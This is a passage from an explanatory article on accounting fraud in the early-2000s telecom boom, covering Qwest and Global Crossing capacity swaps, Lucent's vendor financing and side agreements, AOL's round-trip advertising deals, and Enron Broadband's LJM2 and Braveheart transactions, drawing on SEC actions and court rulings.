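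Qwest settled in 2004 without admitting or denying the allegations, and its $250 million penalty went into a fund for investors. It had already conceded that much of the accounting was wrong when it announced in September 2002 that it would reverse about $950 million of swap revenue. A restatement does not prove intent, however, and no court ruled on the SEC's fraud charges against the company. In 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio of insider trading over shares he had sold in the spring of 2001, but it did not have to decide whether the swap accounting was fraudulent.

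### Global Crossing

Global Crossing recorded IRU sales more cautiously. Its finance chief, Dan Cohrs, gave the House Financial Services Committee the example of a 20-year contract with $20 million paid upfront. Global Crossing would record $1 million as revenue in the first year and the other $19 million as deferred revenue, a liability, because it still owed the buyer 19 years of capacity.

But the company also published two measures of its own that included the money. "Cash revenue" was GAAP revenue plus the cash part of the change in deferred revenue. In Cohrs's example, cash revenue comes to the full $20 million. "Recurring adjusted EBITDA" started with operating profit or loss, added back depreciation and several other costs, and then added the same cash part of the change in deferred revenue. Neither measure deducted what Global Crossing paid for other carriers' capacity. If Northern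 had used these measures, its swap with Southern would have added $100 million to each.

Cohrs said that banks and analysts wanted to know how much cash was coming in to service the company's debts. This is a fair reason to report cash from one-way sales, which Global Crossing could keep and spend, but cash from a swap went straight out again. Analysts nevertheless judged the company mainly by these two measures. By early 2001 it was relying on swaps, which it called "reciprocal transactions", to meet analysts' forecasts. The figures come from the SEC's 2005 cease-and-desist order against the company, except for the $66 million, which is calculated from them by subtraction.

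| | First quarter 2001 | Second quarter 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity sales to other carriers | 43 | 45 |
| Reciprocal deals among them | 9 | 14 |
| Cash from all capacity sales | $567 million | $567 million |
| Cash from reciprocal deals | $375 million | $516 million |
| Reported cash revenue | $1,613 million | $1,620 million |
| Reported adjusted EBITDA | $441 million | $472 million |
| Adjusted EBITDA without reciprocal deals | $66 million | −$43 million |

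Without the reciprocal deals, Global Crossing would have missed analysts' estimates in both quarters. It received $375 million from the swaps in the first quarter, but in return it bought $383 million of capacity and promised to spend another $242 million later, so it lost cash on them.

The cash flow statement hid this because Global Crossing counted the money it received as cash from operations and the money it paid as investment. It reported $21 million of cash from operations in the first quarter, which would have been minus $354 million without the swaps. For the first half of the year it reported $677 million, after counting $890 million from swaps. The SEC gave the first-half figure without swaps as positive $213 million, but subtracting $890 million from $677 million gives minus $213 million.

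Investors had some of this information. Global Crossing reported that its first-quarter cash revenue included $375 million from carriers to which it had "made substantial capital commitments during the quarter", and that those commitments totaled about $625 million. A careful reader could have guessed from this disclosure that the deals were connected.

The SEC still found the disclosure inadequate. Global Crossing had not told investors that its sales depended at least partly on its purchases, that it was relying increasingly on such deals, that it probably could not sustain them, or that they did not increase its cash. It also left out important facts about what it had bought. In eight deals, the capacity was not ready for use by the end of the quarter, and in some cases would not be for a year or more. In four, Global Crossing had not yet chosen which capacity it was buying. In five, it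 said it was buying capacity to resell but never resold it.

Global Crossing's second-quarter figures were also incomplete. The company reported $345 million of cash from such deals but left out one carrier's $170 million purchase of capacity, even though it included that money in cash revenue.

The SEC found that Global Crossing had broken the rules on quarterly reports, which it can enforce without proving intent, but made no finding of fraud. It also found that Cohrs, chief executive Thomas Casey and Joseph Perrone, the head of finance operations, had caused the violation and "knew or should have known" that the disclosure was inadequate. Each executive agreed to pay $100,000 in a parallel civil case. The company paid no penalty, and neither it nor the executives admitted or denied the findings.

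### What the companies told Congress

Executives of both companies had defended the deals at hearings in 2002. Cohrs told the House Financial Services Committee in March that each purchase and each sale stood on its own merits, and that buying capacity was sometimes cheaper and faster than building it. He said the company's accountants had approved recording swaps at fair value if the capacity Global Crossing bought had a valid business purpose and carried different risks and rewards from the capacity it sold. Global Crossing could meet the second condition by selling capacity under operating leases and buying it under capital leases, which are closer to ownership.

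This last argument is weak because the difference lies in the contracts, not the fibre, so two carriers could exchange identical strands and still pass the test.

The business purpose of these deals is harder to judge. *Capacity Swaps by Global Crossing and Qwest* (2002), the record of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearings that autumn, shows members quoting emails in which staff admitted doing deals for the revenue. One Global Crossing sales executive worried in June 2000 about "buying something we don't really need to trade for the revenue". Jim Gorton, the company's general counsel, opposed a deal with a carrier known as 360 because he thought the carrier might go bankrupt. He testified that shortly before the first quarter of 2001 ended, colleagues told him the company needed the deal to make its numbers. Cohrs agreed that the deal mattered for the numbers but said that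 Global Crossing also needed the capacity, and both may have been true.

Cohrs also had to explain why Casey told investors on a 10 May 2001 call that "we did no swaps of capacity back and forth between carriers". Global Crossing had just completed nine reciprocal deals. Cohrs testified that the question had been about "regional swaps", a different kind of deal, and that accountants used "swap" for an exchange with no valid business purpose, a definition few investors on the call could have known.

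Qwest's executives argued that the amounts were small. Afshin Mohebbi, its president, said in March that swaps had supplied about 2 percent of revenue in 2000 and 3.5 percent in 2001. Nacchio told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in October that IRU sales never exceeded 5 percent of annual revenue. According to the SEC's later figures, swaps alone made up 8 percent of Qwest's revenue in 1999. Share of revenue is also the wrong measure when investors are paying for growth, as they were at Qwest.

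Nacchio added that Arthur Andersen, the auditor, had advised on the accounting. Reliance on an auditor is a serious defence to a fraud charge, but only if the auditor knew the terms. Nacchio also said that he had rejected a $680 million IRU deal in June 2001, even though Qwest might miss its target without it. Mohebbi denied knowing of any side agreement that changed the substance of a deal. He took responsibility for the email to Cable & Wireless, which went out under his name, but said he did not recall sending it. He also said that Qwest's lawyers had reviewed the email and that it only set prices for a possible future trade.

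WorldCom's general counsel, Michael Salsbury, also appeared at the March hearing. He said that WorldCom did not take part in such swaps and that accounting issues were not a significant cause of the industry's problems. WorldCom disclosed its false entries three months later.

### Why the SEC treated the companies differently

Qwest and Global Crossing sold network capacity to each other but recorded the sales differently. In June 2001 Qwest sold Global Crossing about $101 million of capacity and recorded nearly $97 million of revenue immediately. When Global Crossing sold capacity to Qwest, it spread the revenue over the term of the contract. Global Crossing's swaps produced little or no profit under GAAP, and its inflated figures appeared mainly in measures whose definitions it had published. Qwest included its inflated figures in GAAP revenue and labeled them misleadingly.

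The evidence of intent also differed. At Global Crossing, Perrone decided in early 2001 that the company should disclose its reciprocal deals separately. He and his colleagues sent the wording to the company's lawyers, its auditor and the chairman of its audit committee, and nobody objected. The SEC held that managers remain responsible for such a disclosure even when their advisers approve it, but people trying to deceive investors do not usually ask so many others to check their work. At Qwest, according to the SEC, executives removed a disclosure, changed dates and concealed promises from their own accountants.

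Global Crossing looks less innocent in its deals with Qwest. James Greenwood, who chaired the autumn hearings, said Global Crossing's staff had agreed to contract terms that would let Qwest record revenue at once, provided Qwest promised orally not to enforce them. In its 2005 suit, the SEC described one such promise, made in a phone call between a Qwest executive and Global Crossing's president. The SEC's order against Global Crossing, issued a month later, does not mention the call.

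Other circumstances may have affected the penalties. Global Crossing had left bankruptcy 16 months earlier. It had also waived its right to keep some legal advice confidential, which the SEC called significant cooperation. The SEC did not explain in its order why the company paid nothing. Both companies settled, so no court compared their conduct.

### Later rules on exchanges

In August 2002, the SEC's staff rejected Global Crossing's argument about leases. They told accountants to judge a swap by whether the underlying assets were similar, regardless of how the carriers had classified the leases. Carriers therefore had to record most swaps of fibre capacity at book value, and Global Crossing announced in October that it would restate its accounts on that basis.

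In December 2004 the Financial Accounting Standards Board dropped the exception for similar productive assets, effective mid-2005. Companies now generally record an exchange at fair value if it has "commercial substance", meaning they expect it to change their future cash flows significantly. If Northern receives Pacific capacity that new customers will pay for, the exchange may pass this test. If it receives more fibre on a route where its own is already idle, it should record the new fibre at the book value of the capacity it gave up and report no gain. The new rule is more lenient in some cases, because an exchange of similar assets that passes the test can now produce a gain that the old rule would have prohibited. The test also depends on managers' forecasts of demand, which were badly wrong in 2001.

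The lease rules that took effect in 2019 address Qwest's practice more directly. A share of a cable's capacity no longer counts as a specific asset unless it is substantially all of that capacity, so a carrier that sells a smaller share is normally providing a service and must spread the revenue over time. A carrier can still lease out a separate strand of fibre and sometimes record that revenue at once. The rules on exchanges do not cover a supplier that invests cash in its own customer, as in some reciprocal deals among AI companies.

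## Lucent and AOL: sellers that funded their own customers

A swap requires two carriers with capacity to sell, but a supplier with cash or good credit can create sales on its own by funding its customers' purchases. If the supplier lends the money expecting repayment, and the customer needs the product, this is vendor financing, which is legal and common. If the supplier provides the money only so that it can come back as revenue, the deal is a round trip, and GAAP does not allow the supplier to record a sale.

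Lucent, the telephone equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996, promised billions of dollars of credit to its customers. In 2000, some of its managers also made secret promises so that Lucent could record sales sooner. The internet provider America Online (AOL) paid some suppliers extra so that they would buy advertising from it. The SEC accused both companies of fraud, but it did not object to Lucent's loans.

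### How a supplier lends to its customer

Some carriers considered a supplier's bid only if it came with long-term financing, according to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001). Lucent, Nortel, Motorola and other equipment makers competed on these terms, and Tech Monitor described Lucent as the most aggressive.

Suppose a supplier sells a new carrier $100 million of equipment that cost $60 million to make, and lends it the full price. The supplier records a sale and a loan receivable, which is an asset. In the second year the carrier misses its targets, and the supplier expects to lose $30 million of the loan. It records that amount as an expense, called a provision, and adds it to a reserve that reduces the loan's recorded value. In the third year the carrier goes bankrupt and the supplier recovers $20 million. The table leaves out interest and tax.

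| Supplier's accounts, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cost of the equipment | −60 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Provision for bad debt | 0 | −30 | −50 | −80 |
| Profit | 40 | −30 | −50 | −40 |
| Cash | −60 | 0 | 20 | −40 |
| Loan at year end, after the reserve | 100 | 70 | 0 | |

In the first year the supplier reports a profit of $40 million, although it has spent $60 million and received nothing. The loss appears later as an expense, while the $100 million of revenue stays in the first year's accounts, so an investor who follows only revenue will not see the loss.

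The lending can still be sensible. A bank that lent $100 million and recovered $20 million would lose $80 million, but the supplier would lose only $40 million because the equipment cost it $60 million. Lucent's gross margin in fiscal 2000 was about 40 percent, as in this example, so it could afford to lend to carriers that a bank would turn down. The danger is that many borrowers fail at once. Young carriers competed for the same customers and relied on the same investors, so a failure at one was a bad sign for the others.

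Under GAAP, a supplier can immediately record a sale it financed only if it is reasonably sure of collecting the money. Lucent judged this partly by whether it could sell the loan to a bank or another investor. That is reasonable evidence in normal times, but in a boom it mostly shows that other lenders are optimistic too.

### Lucent's loans and Winstar

At the end of September 2000, Lucent had promised its customers $8.1 billion in financing, of which $6.7 billion was loans and the rest guarantees of loans from others. Customers had drawn $2.0 billion. A year later the total promised had fallen to $5.3 billion, but the amount drawn had risen to $3.0 billion. Lucent held reserves of $2.1 billion against the amount drawn, which means it expected to lose about 70 cents of every dollar drawn.

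Lucent Technologies recorded provisions for bad debts and customer financing of $66 million in fiscal 1999, $505 million in 2000 and $2.249 billion in 2001. Three customers, including Winstar and the Australian carrier One.Tel, accounted for about 60 percent of the 2001 figure. Lucent set aside another $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002.

The 2001 provisions were only about a ninth of that year's pre-tax loss of $19.9 billion, most of which came from restructuring. Lucent's US revenue also fell by about $6 billion in fiscal 2001. The company attributed roughly half of the decline to its largest customers and most of the rest to the collapse of new local carriers. A supplier that finances weak customers can therefore lose both the money it lent them and their future orders.

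Winstar connected office buildings to its network by rooftop radio. In October 1998 Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line, secured by nearly all of Winstar's assets, and agreed to build its network. According to *In re Winstar Communications* (Sloviter, 2009), an appeals court ruling on the two companies' later dispute, Winstar had to buy 65 percent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 percent after that, or pay a surcharge. By May 2000 Winstar had borrowed about $1.2 billion, which it repaid in full with a new bank loan and other money it had raised. Lucent then opened a second $2 billion line, of which Winstar could borrow up to $1 billion at a time.

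Vendor financing worked as intended on the first credit line, though Winstar repaid Lucent with money from other lenders and investors rather than from profits. By November 2000 Winstar owed Lucent about $690 million on the second line, and new lenders were harder to find.

Some of the lending was circular. *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* (Rosenthal, 2005), a bankruptcy judge's opinion, describes how a Winstar subsidiary did construction work that Lucent had contracted to do. Lucent lent Winstar the money to pay Lucent, which then paid the subsidiary. About $325 million reached the subsidiary between January 1999 and October 2000. Lucent recorded no revenue from these payments because it did not control the work. Winstar wanted the arrangement because it could record the cost as an asset. Circular payments do not by themselves break accounting rules, but reporting them as a sale that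 did not really take place does.

Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April 2001 and sued Lucent the same day. Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from the estate but ended up having to give money back. In December 2000 Winstar had raised $200 million from Siemens, a rival equipment maker, and wanted to keep at least half. The credit agreement entitled Lucent to the money. Lucent threatened to stop lending unless Winstar handed it over, and Winstar paid $188.2 million.

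A bankruptcy trustee can normally recover only payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, but the limit is a year if the creditor was an "insider" that did not deal with the company at arm's length. After a 21-day trial, Rosenthal decided that Lucent was an insider. He found that Winstar bought on average eight times as much from Lucent in the last month of a quarter as in other months, that it had no need for much of what it bought, and that some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse.

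Lucent argued on appeal that it had only bargained hard, and that Winstar's managers had chosen to stay on good terms with their main supplier. Sloviter replied that a lender may press a borrower to repay its debts, but that Lucent had pushed Winstar into buying things it did not need. The court upheld the order to return the $188.2 million. Both rulings were about who should be paid in a bankruptcy, so neither is a finding of securities fraud.

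### Lucent's side agreements

In a 2004 complaint, the SEC alleged that Lucent had improperly recorded $1.148 billion of revenue and $470 million of pre-tax income in the fiscal year that ended in September 2000. The case concerned promises that Lucent's managers made outside the company's written contracts.

| $ million | Revenue | Pre-tax income |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded too early within the year | 511 | 91 |
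| Not valid at all in that year | 637 | 379 |
| Total | 1,148 | 470 |

The largest sales were to two distributors, Anixter and Graybar. Lucent had previously recorded revenue from such sales only when the distributor resold the equipment. In fiscal 1999 it began recording the revenue on delivery, which GAAP allowed only if the distributor took on the risk that the goods would not sell. According to the SEC, Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales, and her deputy Leslie Dorn promised the distributors that Lucent would find other buyers or take the equipment back. Before a $110 million order in September 2000 for equipment it meant to resell to WorldCom, Anixter asked for that promise in writing. Aversano allegedly refused, repeated the promise orally and told Lucent's chief accountant that the written terms were the whole agreement. In December Lucent agreed to take back $352 million of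 unsold goods from the two distributors.

One deal in the complaint came close to a round trip. In September 2000 Lucent needed revenue before its financial year closed, so it asked Winstar to buy a pool of software. Lucent first proposed $25 million, but within nine days the price had risen to $135 million. David Ackerman, the Winstar executive handling the deal, wrote to his president, "There is not much I can give them that we really need."

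Ackerman agreed to the price because Lucent gave much of it back. The two companies properly documented a $10 million credit. They put the other concessions in separate letters: a $35 million credit against future purchases, a $45 million credit for a network laboratory, and lower equipment prices. Lucent's managers signed the letters on 29 September but dated them October so the accountants would not connect them with the sale. After the credits, the net price to Winstar was at most $45 million for software that, on the trial evidence, was worth less than $20 million to it. Lucent recorded $125 million of revenue with no matching cost, equal to 26 percent of its pre-tax income for the quarter.

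Rosenthal called the transaction "simply a sham" and found that Lucent had in effect funded the purchase in advance, because the credits were due before Winstar's payments. Lucent later conceded that its accounting for the deal was wrong.

The complaint also covered three sales, worth $176 million, that the SEC blamed on weak internal controls rather than fraud. These were reporting violations in the sense used earlier, and they included $58 million of equipment that Global Crossing had ordered but Lucent had not shipped.

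Lucent corrected much of this quickly, announcing in November and December 2000 that it would remove $679 million of revenue. Its shares fell about 16 percent after the first announcement and 13 percent after the second. The correction came before Lucent filed its annual report and covered all $637 million of revenue that was not valid in that year. The false figures were therefore in its quarterly reports and October earnings announcement, not in the annual report.

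The SEC (2004) charged Lucent and ten people, including Ackerman. Accounting Today's *Lucent Pays $25M to Settle Charges, SEC Charges 10* reported that Lucent paid $25 million without admitting or denying the allegations and did not have to restate its accounts. The penalty was for failing to cooperate with the investigation, so its size is a poor guide to how seriously the SEC took the accounting.

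### AOL's round trips

AOL had broken accounting rules before. In 1995 and 1996 it recorded the cost of recruiting subscribers as an asset, much as WorldCom later did with line costs, and so reported profits in six quarters that should have shown losses. It settled with the SEC over this in May 2000. By then it had agreed to merge with Time Warner in a deal that valued the combined company at about $200 billion. Investors were watching its online advertising revenue, and that summer the online advertising market began to shrink.

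The SEC (2005) alleged in its complaint against Time Warner that AOL began its round trips within weeks of that settlement. One of the first involved a California company that made AOL's network equipment. In 1998 AOL had agreed to buy $300 million of equipment over three years, and it had done so by June 2000. When the supplier asked for a new commitment, AOL offered to buy another $250 million and negotiated a discount of 15 percent, or $37.5 million.

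AOL then gave up the discount and agreed to pay the full $250 million if the supplier bought $37.5 million of advertising. The two companies wrote the contracts to hide the connection.

| $ million | If AOL had taken the discount | What AOL did |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the supplier for equipment | 212.5 | 250 |
| Received from the supplier for advertising | 0 | 37.5 |
| Net cash paid | 212.5 | 212.5 |
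| Advertising revenue | 0 | 37.5 |
| Recorded cost of the equipment | 212.5 | 250 |

AOL had the same amount of cash either way, but it reported profit earlier, as Northern and Southern did in their swap. If the equipment lasted five years, profit would be $30 million higher in the first year and $7.5 million lower in each of the next four.

The advertising hardly mattered to either side. AOL could run it wherever and whenever it liked, up to $25 million in a quarter. When AOL fell short of its advertising target in the third quarter of 2000, it got the supplier's oral approval to run all $37.5 million at once. AOL charged 175 percent more than its list price, which implies that the same advertising would normally have cost about $13.6 million.

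In another deal, AOL had agreed to pay $30 million for a licence from a software company that had already refused to buy advertising. Hours before they signed, AOL offered $20 million more for the licence, with no change to its terms, if the company would spend $20 million on advertising. They agreed to wire the payments to each other simultaneously, and both could then report extra revenue.

In the largest item, the German media group Bertelsmann spent its own money, so the deal was not strictly a round trip. Bertelsmann had the right to sell AOL its stake in AOL Europe for $6.75 billion, but AOL could choose to pay in stock. Bertelsmann wanted a guarantee of cash and offered to pay for it. AOL asked it to pay by buying advertising, for $125 million in March 2001 and $275 million that December. The SEC objected that Bertelsmann had paid for a change to a contract and AOL had recorded the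 payment as advertising revenue. AOL also recorded payments from several legal settlements as advertising revenue.

AOL also used warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. PurchasePro, a software company, offered AOL warrants for referring customers. In late 2000 AOL itself bought $10 million of PurchasePro's products and received $30 million of warrants. The companies falsified documents to make AOL's purchases look like referrals. PurchasePro recorded $10 million of revenue, and AOL recorded the $20 million difference.

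AOL applied the same method to its subscriber count. In 2001 it persuaded a retailer to buy 350,000 subscriptions for the retailer's employees by paying the retailer more under another contract. AOL counted the subscriptions even though it knew few people covered by such bulk deals ever signed up.

Time Warner reversed $190 million of revenue in 2002, most of it from online advertising. According to the magazine CFO, it agreed in the 2005 settlement to reverse about $500 million more and pay a $300 million penalty. CFO also reported that the company, its finance chief and two of its senior accountants settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC planned for the penalty to go to investors. In 2008 the SEC sued former executives, including the AOL division's finance chief, alleging that they gave buyers money for advertising the buyers "did not want or need".

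The SEC alleged that AOL and Homestore, which published property listings online, used side agreements and false documents to make it look as if third parties were buying advertising, when Homestore was in effect buying its own revenue. Homestore overstated its revenue by about $38 million on deals involving AOL, and AOL overstated its own by at least $8.5 million. Several Homestore executives, including its former finance chief, pleaded guilty to criminal charges, so the evidence of fraud at Homestore goes well beyond a civil settlement.

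### Telling a loan from a round trip

The SEC based its case on the principle that accounts should follow the substance of a deal rather than its legal form. A seller should not record revenue when cash merely circulates between it and a customer that does not need the product, would not normally buy it at that time, or buys more than it needs. In practice, this means asking whether the buyer wanted the product and could pay for it, and whether the price was fair.

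| Deal | Did the buyer want the product? | Could it pay? | Was the price fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winstar's purchases on the first credit line | Mostly, as far as the record shows | Yes, it repaid $1.2 billion | No clear sign otherwise |
| Winstar's software, September 2000 | Less than $20 million of it | Doubtful without Lucent's credits | No, it gave up its contract discount |
| AOL's equipment supplier | No sign that it did | Yes, with the discount AOL gave up | No, 175 percent above list price |
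| Bertelsmann's advertising | No | Yes | No, the contract change set the price |

The main question about an ordinary vendor loan is whether the customer can repay it. If the customer wants the equipment but probably cannot repay the loan, the sale is real but the supplier should not record all the revenue yet. Ability to pay is a poor test for round trips, because AOL's partners included large companies that could easily have paid with their own money. It is more useful to ask whether the buyer needed the product and whether the price was reasonable. A buyer that has refused a product and then accepts it at an inflated price, on the day the seller agrees to pay it more for something else, is probably not buying because it wants the product.

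When a seller funds its customer, each purchase should be checked separately to see whether the sale was genuine. Winstar used Lucent's credit for equipment that it installed and for equipment that it left in boxes, so its approval as a borrower did not show that every sale to it was genuine. Purchases by the chip customers that Nvidia invests in should also be checked individually, as should the round-trip transactions alleged at some AI start-ups.

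Lucent expected carriers to repay its loans and lost money when they failed, so it also had a reason to care whether they had a workable business. AOL did not need its equipment supplier to repay anything, because it had already recovered the $37.5 million through the advertising.

Since 2018, GAAP has explicitly required a company that buys goods or services from its own customer to subtract from revenue anything it pays above their fair value. AOL paid $250 million for equipment it could have bought for $212.5 million, so under this rule the $37.5 million difference would cancel the advertising revenue exactly. A loan or share purchase on market terms is not an overpayment, so an accountant has to judge whether the terms match the market.

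### What investors could have seen

Lucent's problems were partly visible in its accounts. *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, an accountant's notes on the company, quotes the annual report for fiscal 2000, which disclosed the $6.7 billion of promised loans. Lucent's profit was also failing to turn into cash. The figures below come from the 2001 report, which excludes its chip business, so they differ somewhat from those investors originally saw.

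| $ million | Fiscal 1999 | Fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from continuing operations | 2,369 | 1,433 |
| Cash from operations | −1,600 | −703 |
| Provision for bad debts and customer financing | 66 | 505 |

Over two years Lucent reported $3.8 billion of profit while its operations used $2.3 billion of cash. Its average time to collect payment from customers rose from 95 days to 114 during fiscal 2000. In October 2000, before admitting any accounting problem, Lucent issued a profit warning, citing credit concerns about newer carriers. Its shares fell almost 23 percent, according to Computerworld's *Lucent shares hammered Q4 profit warning*.

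These figures justified questions but did not reveal fraud. Unsold inventory used more cash in fiscal 2000 than customers' unpaid bills did, and part of the inventory was for long-term projects. Slow payment could equally result from a borrower's weak finances, generous contract terms or a distributor's secret right to return the goods. The oral promises to Anixter appeared nowhere in the accounts.

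AOL's round trips were harder to spot because its partners paid their bills, using money AOL had already given them or had let them keep by giving up a discount. No unpaid bills built up, so AOL had no bad debts to reserve against. The equipment deal also increased AOL's cash flow from operations by $37.5 million, just as swaps had increased Global Crossing's.

That deal would not have changed AOL's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending, so an investor could have compared free cash flow with the growth in advertising revenue. But AOL had also inflated its free cash flow by wrongly leaving AOL Europe's results out of its consolidated accounts, and $37.5 million was a small sum for a company that size. The more practical warning sign was that AOL kept meeting its advertising targets while the online advertising market was shrinking. AOL could have been taking business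 from weaker rivals, and an investor could have ruled that out only by seeing AOL's contracts with its suppliers.

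## Enron Broadband: selling unused fibre to a related partnership

Enron, the Houston energy trader, sold spare fibre in June 2000 to a partnership that its finance chief ran. Six months later it sold a share in a video service that had barely begun testing, and recorded the price as profit. In both deals, the accounting depended on whether the buyer was independent of Enron and had its own money at risk.

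Enron entered telecoms by buying Portland General, an Oregon utility, in 1997, according to DatacenterDynamics' *The unmaking of Enron Broadband*. Its subsidiary Enron Broadband Services laid thousands of miles of fibre and bought rights to thousands more, planning to trade network capacity and deliver video. The SEC alleged in a 2003 complaint that the subsidiary had no recurring revenue in 2000 and nearly all its income that year came from one-time asset sales and swaps.

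### The 3 percent rule

A special purpose entity is a company, partnership or trust set up for one narrow purpose, such as owning a building or a bundle of fibre. Many are created for ordinary business reasons. A lender may charge less if it has first claim on a particular asset, and several investors can share a project that none would fund alone.

The presumption under GAAP is that a company will consolidate an entity it controls, which means adding the entity's assets, debts and results to its own. *Report of Investigation*, by three Enron directors (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), sets out the two conditions that overcame this presumption at the time. An independent owner had to invest equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets and keep it at risk throughout, and that owner had to control the entity. The SEC's staff regarded 3 percent as a minimum that might be too low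 in some cases.

Suppose a carrier has fibre recorded at $40 million. A new entity borrows $97 million from a bank, takes $3 million from an outside investor and pays the carrier $100 million for the fibre.

| Carrier's accounts, $ million | Entity left off the balance sheet | Entity consolidated |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received | 100 | 100 |
| Profit | 60 | 0 |
| Bank debt | 0 | 97 |
| Fibre still recorded as an asset | 0 | 40 |

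Lenders often wanted the sponsor to guarantee the debt as well. If it did, the outside investor's $3 million was the only money in the entity that the sponsor had not promised to repay. If the sponsor also promised to return the $3 million, even orally, nobody else bore any risk and the entity failed the test.

### The sale to LJM2

Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, ran a partnership called LJM2, to which institutions and other investors had committed $394 million. Enron's board knew about the conflict of interest when it approved the arrangement in 1999. The directors expected Enron's divisions to sell to LJM2 only when it offered the best price.

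In mid-May 2000 the broadband division decided to sell some unlit fibre by the end of June to meet its second-quarter numbers. As the deadline approached, its staff felt they had to sell to LJM2, the related partnership. Enron's *LJM Approval Sheet* (2000), dated 30 June, describes a seven-year indefeasible right of use (IRU) for 38 strands along the 2,169 miles between Salt Lake City and Houston. At $1,100 per mile for each strand, the fibre cost $90.7 million, and seven years of maintenance added $4.1 million. Enron would lend the buyer 70 percent of the total.

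The final amounts were slightly larger, according to Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing the company made less than a month before its bankruptcy.

| $ million | Planned, June 2000 | Reported, November 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 94.8 | 100 |
| Cash from LJM2 | 28.4 | 30 |
| Note owed to Enron | 66.3 | 70 |
| Profit | About 50 | 67 |

Powers and colleagues put the profit at $54 million. In its annual report for 2000, Enron called the $67 million a "gross margin", so the lower figure may be the profit after other costs. On either figure, Enron recorded far more profit than it had received in cash.

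Fastow, Enron's finance chief, joined the negotiations in late June on LJM2's side. He was angry that Enron was offering LJM2 fibre that nobody had yet certified as usable, and complained to the broadband division's negotiators and its general counsel. They were supposed to get the best deal for Enron, but bargaining hard meant angering Fastow. Kenneth Rice, the division's chief executive, and Enron's chief accounting officer agreed to improve the terms. LJM2 would earn at most 18 percent a year if Enron resold the fibre within two years, and up to 25 percent if it took longer.

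These terms made LJM2 more like a lender than an owner. Enron found the buyers, and for the first two years Enron would keep everything left after repayment of its note and LJM2's capped return. LJM2 could lose its $30 million if the fibre lost value, but Enron bore any larger loss because the companies that owed it the other $70 million had no significant asset except the fibre. LJM2 therefore seems not to have taken on enough of the benefits and risks of ownership for Enron to record the whole price of the IRU at once.

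LJM2 soon sold part of the fibre to other telecom companies for $40 million, and Enron recorded a $20.3 million fee on the sale. Added to the original $67 million, this brought Enron's pre-tax profit from the fibre to $87.3 million. In December LJM2 sold the rest for $113 million to a new special purpose entity and used some of the money to repay Enron's note. LJM2 made $2.4 million on its $30 million in about six months, an annual rate of roughly 17 percent, just under the cap.

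The repayment left Enron with most of its risk. To support the December purchase, Enron signed a derivative contract that protected some of the new entity's lenders, so it exchanged a $70 million risk on LJM2's note for a $61 million risk on the contract. Powers and colleagues were told that substantial industry buyers eventually bought all the fibre for cash or letters of credit. That account and the December purchase can both be true if the new entity later resold its share, but the $113 million is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid in 2000.

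Enron disclosed the sale in its annual report for 2000, including the price, the note and the $67 million margin. The report said that a senior officer ran the buyer but did not name Fastow, and it omitted the cap on LJM2's return and the support for the December buyer. Enron did not change its accounting for the sale when it restated its accounts in November 2001, and the SEC did not charge the sale as fraud in its complaint against the broadband executives. The accounting was doubtful and the disclosure was thin, but the evidence of fraud is much stronger for Braveheart than for this sale.

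### Braveheart

In April 2000 the broadband division signed a long-term agreement with Blockbuster, the largest US video rental chain, to send films to customers' homes over the internet. Blockbuster would obtain the rights, and Enron would deliver the films and bill the customers. According to the SEC, Enron did not yet have the technology, and Blockbuster did not have internet rights to new films and warned that getting them could take years.

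By late summer the division expected to miss its earnings target for the year. Kevin Howard, its head of finance, asked a colleague whether the Blockbuster contract could produce profit before the end of December. The resulting plan, code-named Braveheart, had four steps:

1. Estimate what Enron would earn from the contract over its life.
2. Transfer the contract to a new joint venture.
3. Sell an outside investor a share of the venture's future income.
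4. Record the sale price as profit at once.

The value of such a share depends on the forecast. For example, if Enron had predicted income of $18 million a year for ten years and discounted it at 10 percent, the share would have been worth about $111 million. Enron had paid almost nothing for the contract, so it would have recorded nearly the whole price as profit before the service had more than a few test customers.

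Enron set up the venture in December 2000 with nCube, a small company that supplied it with video technology, and an investment vehicle owned by a trust that Enron controlled. Enron sold most of its expected income from the venture to Hawaii 125-0, an entity that the Canadian Imperial Bank of Commerce (CIBC) had created. It recorded $53 million of profit from the sale in the fourth quarter of 2000 and another $58 million in the first quarter of 2001. Blockbuster considered the trial too small to list in its own accounts. "I don't know how anyone could have been booking revenues," its spokeswoman said, according to Sound & Vision's *Blockbuster Baffled by Enron Claims*.

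Selling a stream of future income is legitimate if the buyer could lose the money it pays, in this case $111 million. The SEC alleged that neither outside party had taken that risk. Howard allegedly promised nCube that it would leave the venture early in 2001 with its money back and a fixed profit of $100,000 to $200,000. Michael Krautz, the division's senior accountant on the deal, allegedly told nCube that putting this in writing would "blow the accounting treatment".

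In a separate complaint against CIBC, the SEC described 34 deals between 1998 and 2001 in which the bank in effect lent Enron $2.66 billion while Enron reported asset sales. The entities that bought the assets were funded with 97 percent debt and 3 percent equity, and CIBC provided the equity. Enron guaranteed the debt in most of the deals, and Fastow assured CIBC orally that it would get its equity back. The bank's staff called this "trust me" equity and recorded the assurances in emails and credit applications. CIBC settled for $80 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

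Enron also took inconsistent positions on who controlled the venture. To keep the venture off its balance sheet, Enron needed partners that shared control. But Enron could not transfer the Blockbuster contract to a company it didn't control without Blockbuster's consent, which Blockbuster refused. Enron's lawyers decided the transfer was allowed because Krautz had told them Enron would control the venture.

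By then Blockbuster had the right to cancel the contract, because Enron had missed a December deadline for signing up four regional phone companies. The two companies agreed to wait until March, and the SEC alleged that Enron wanted the delay largely to protect Braveheart. They ended the contract on 9 March 2001, in the quarter for which Enron recorded the second $58 million.

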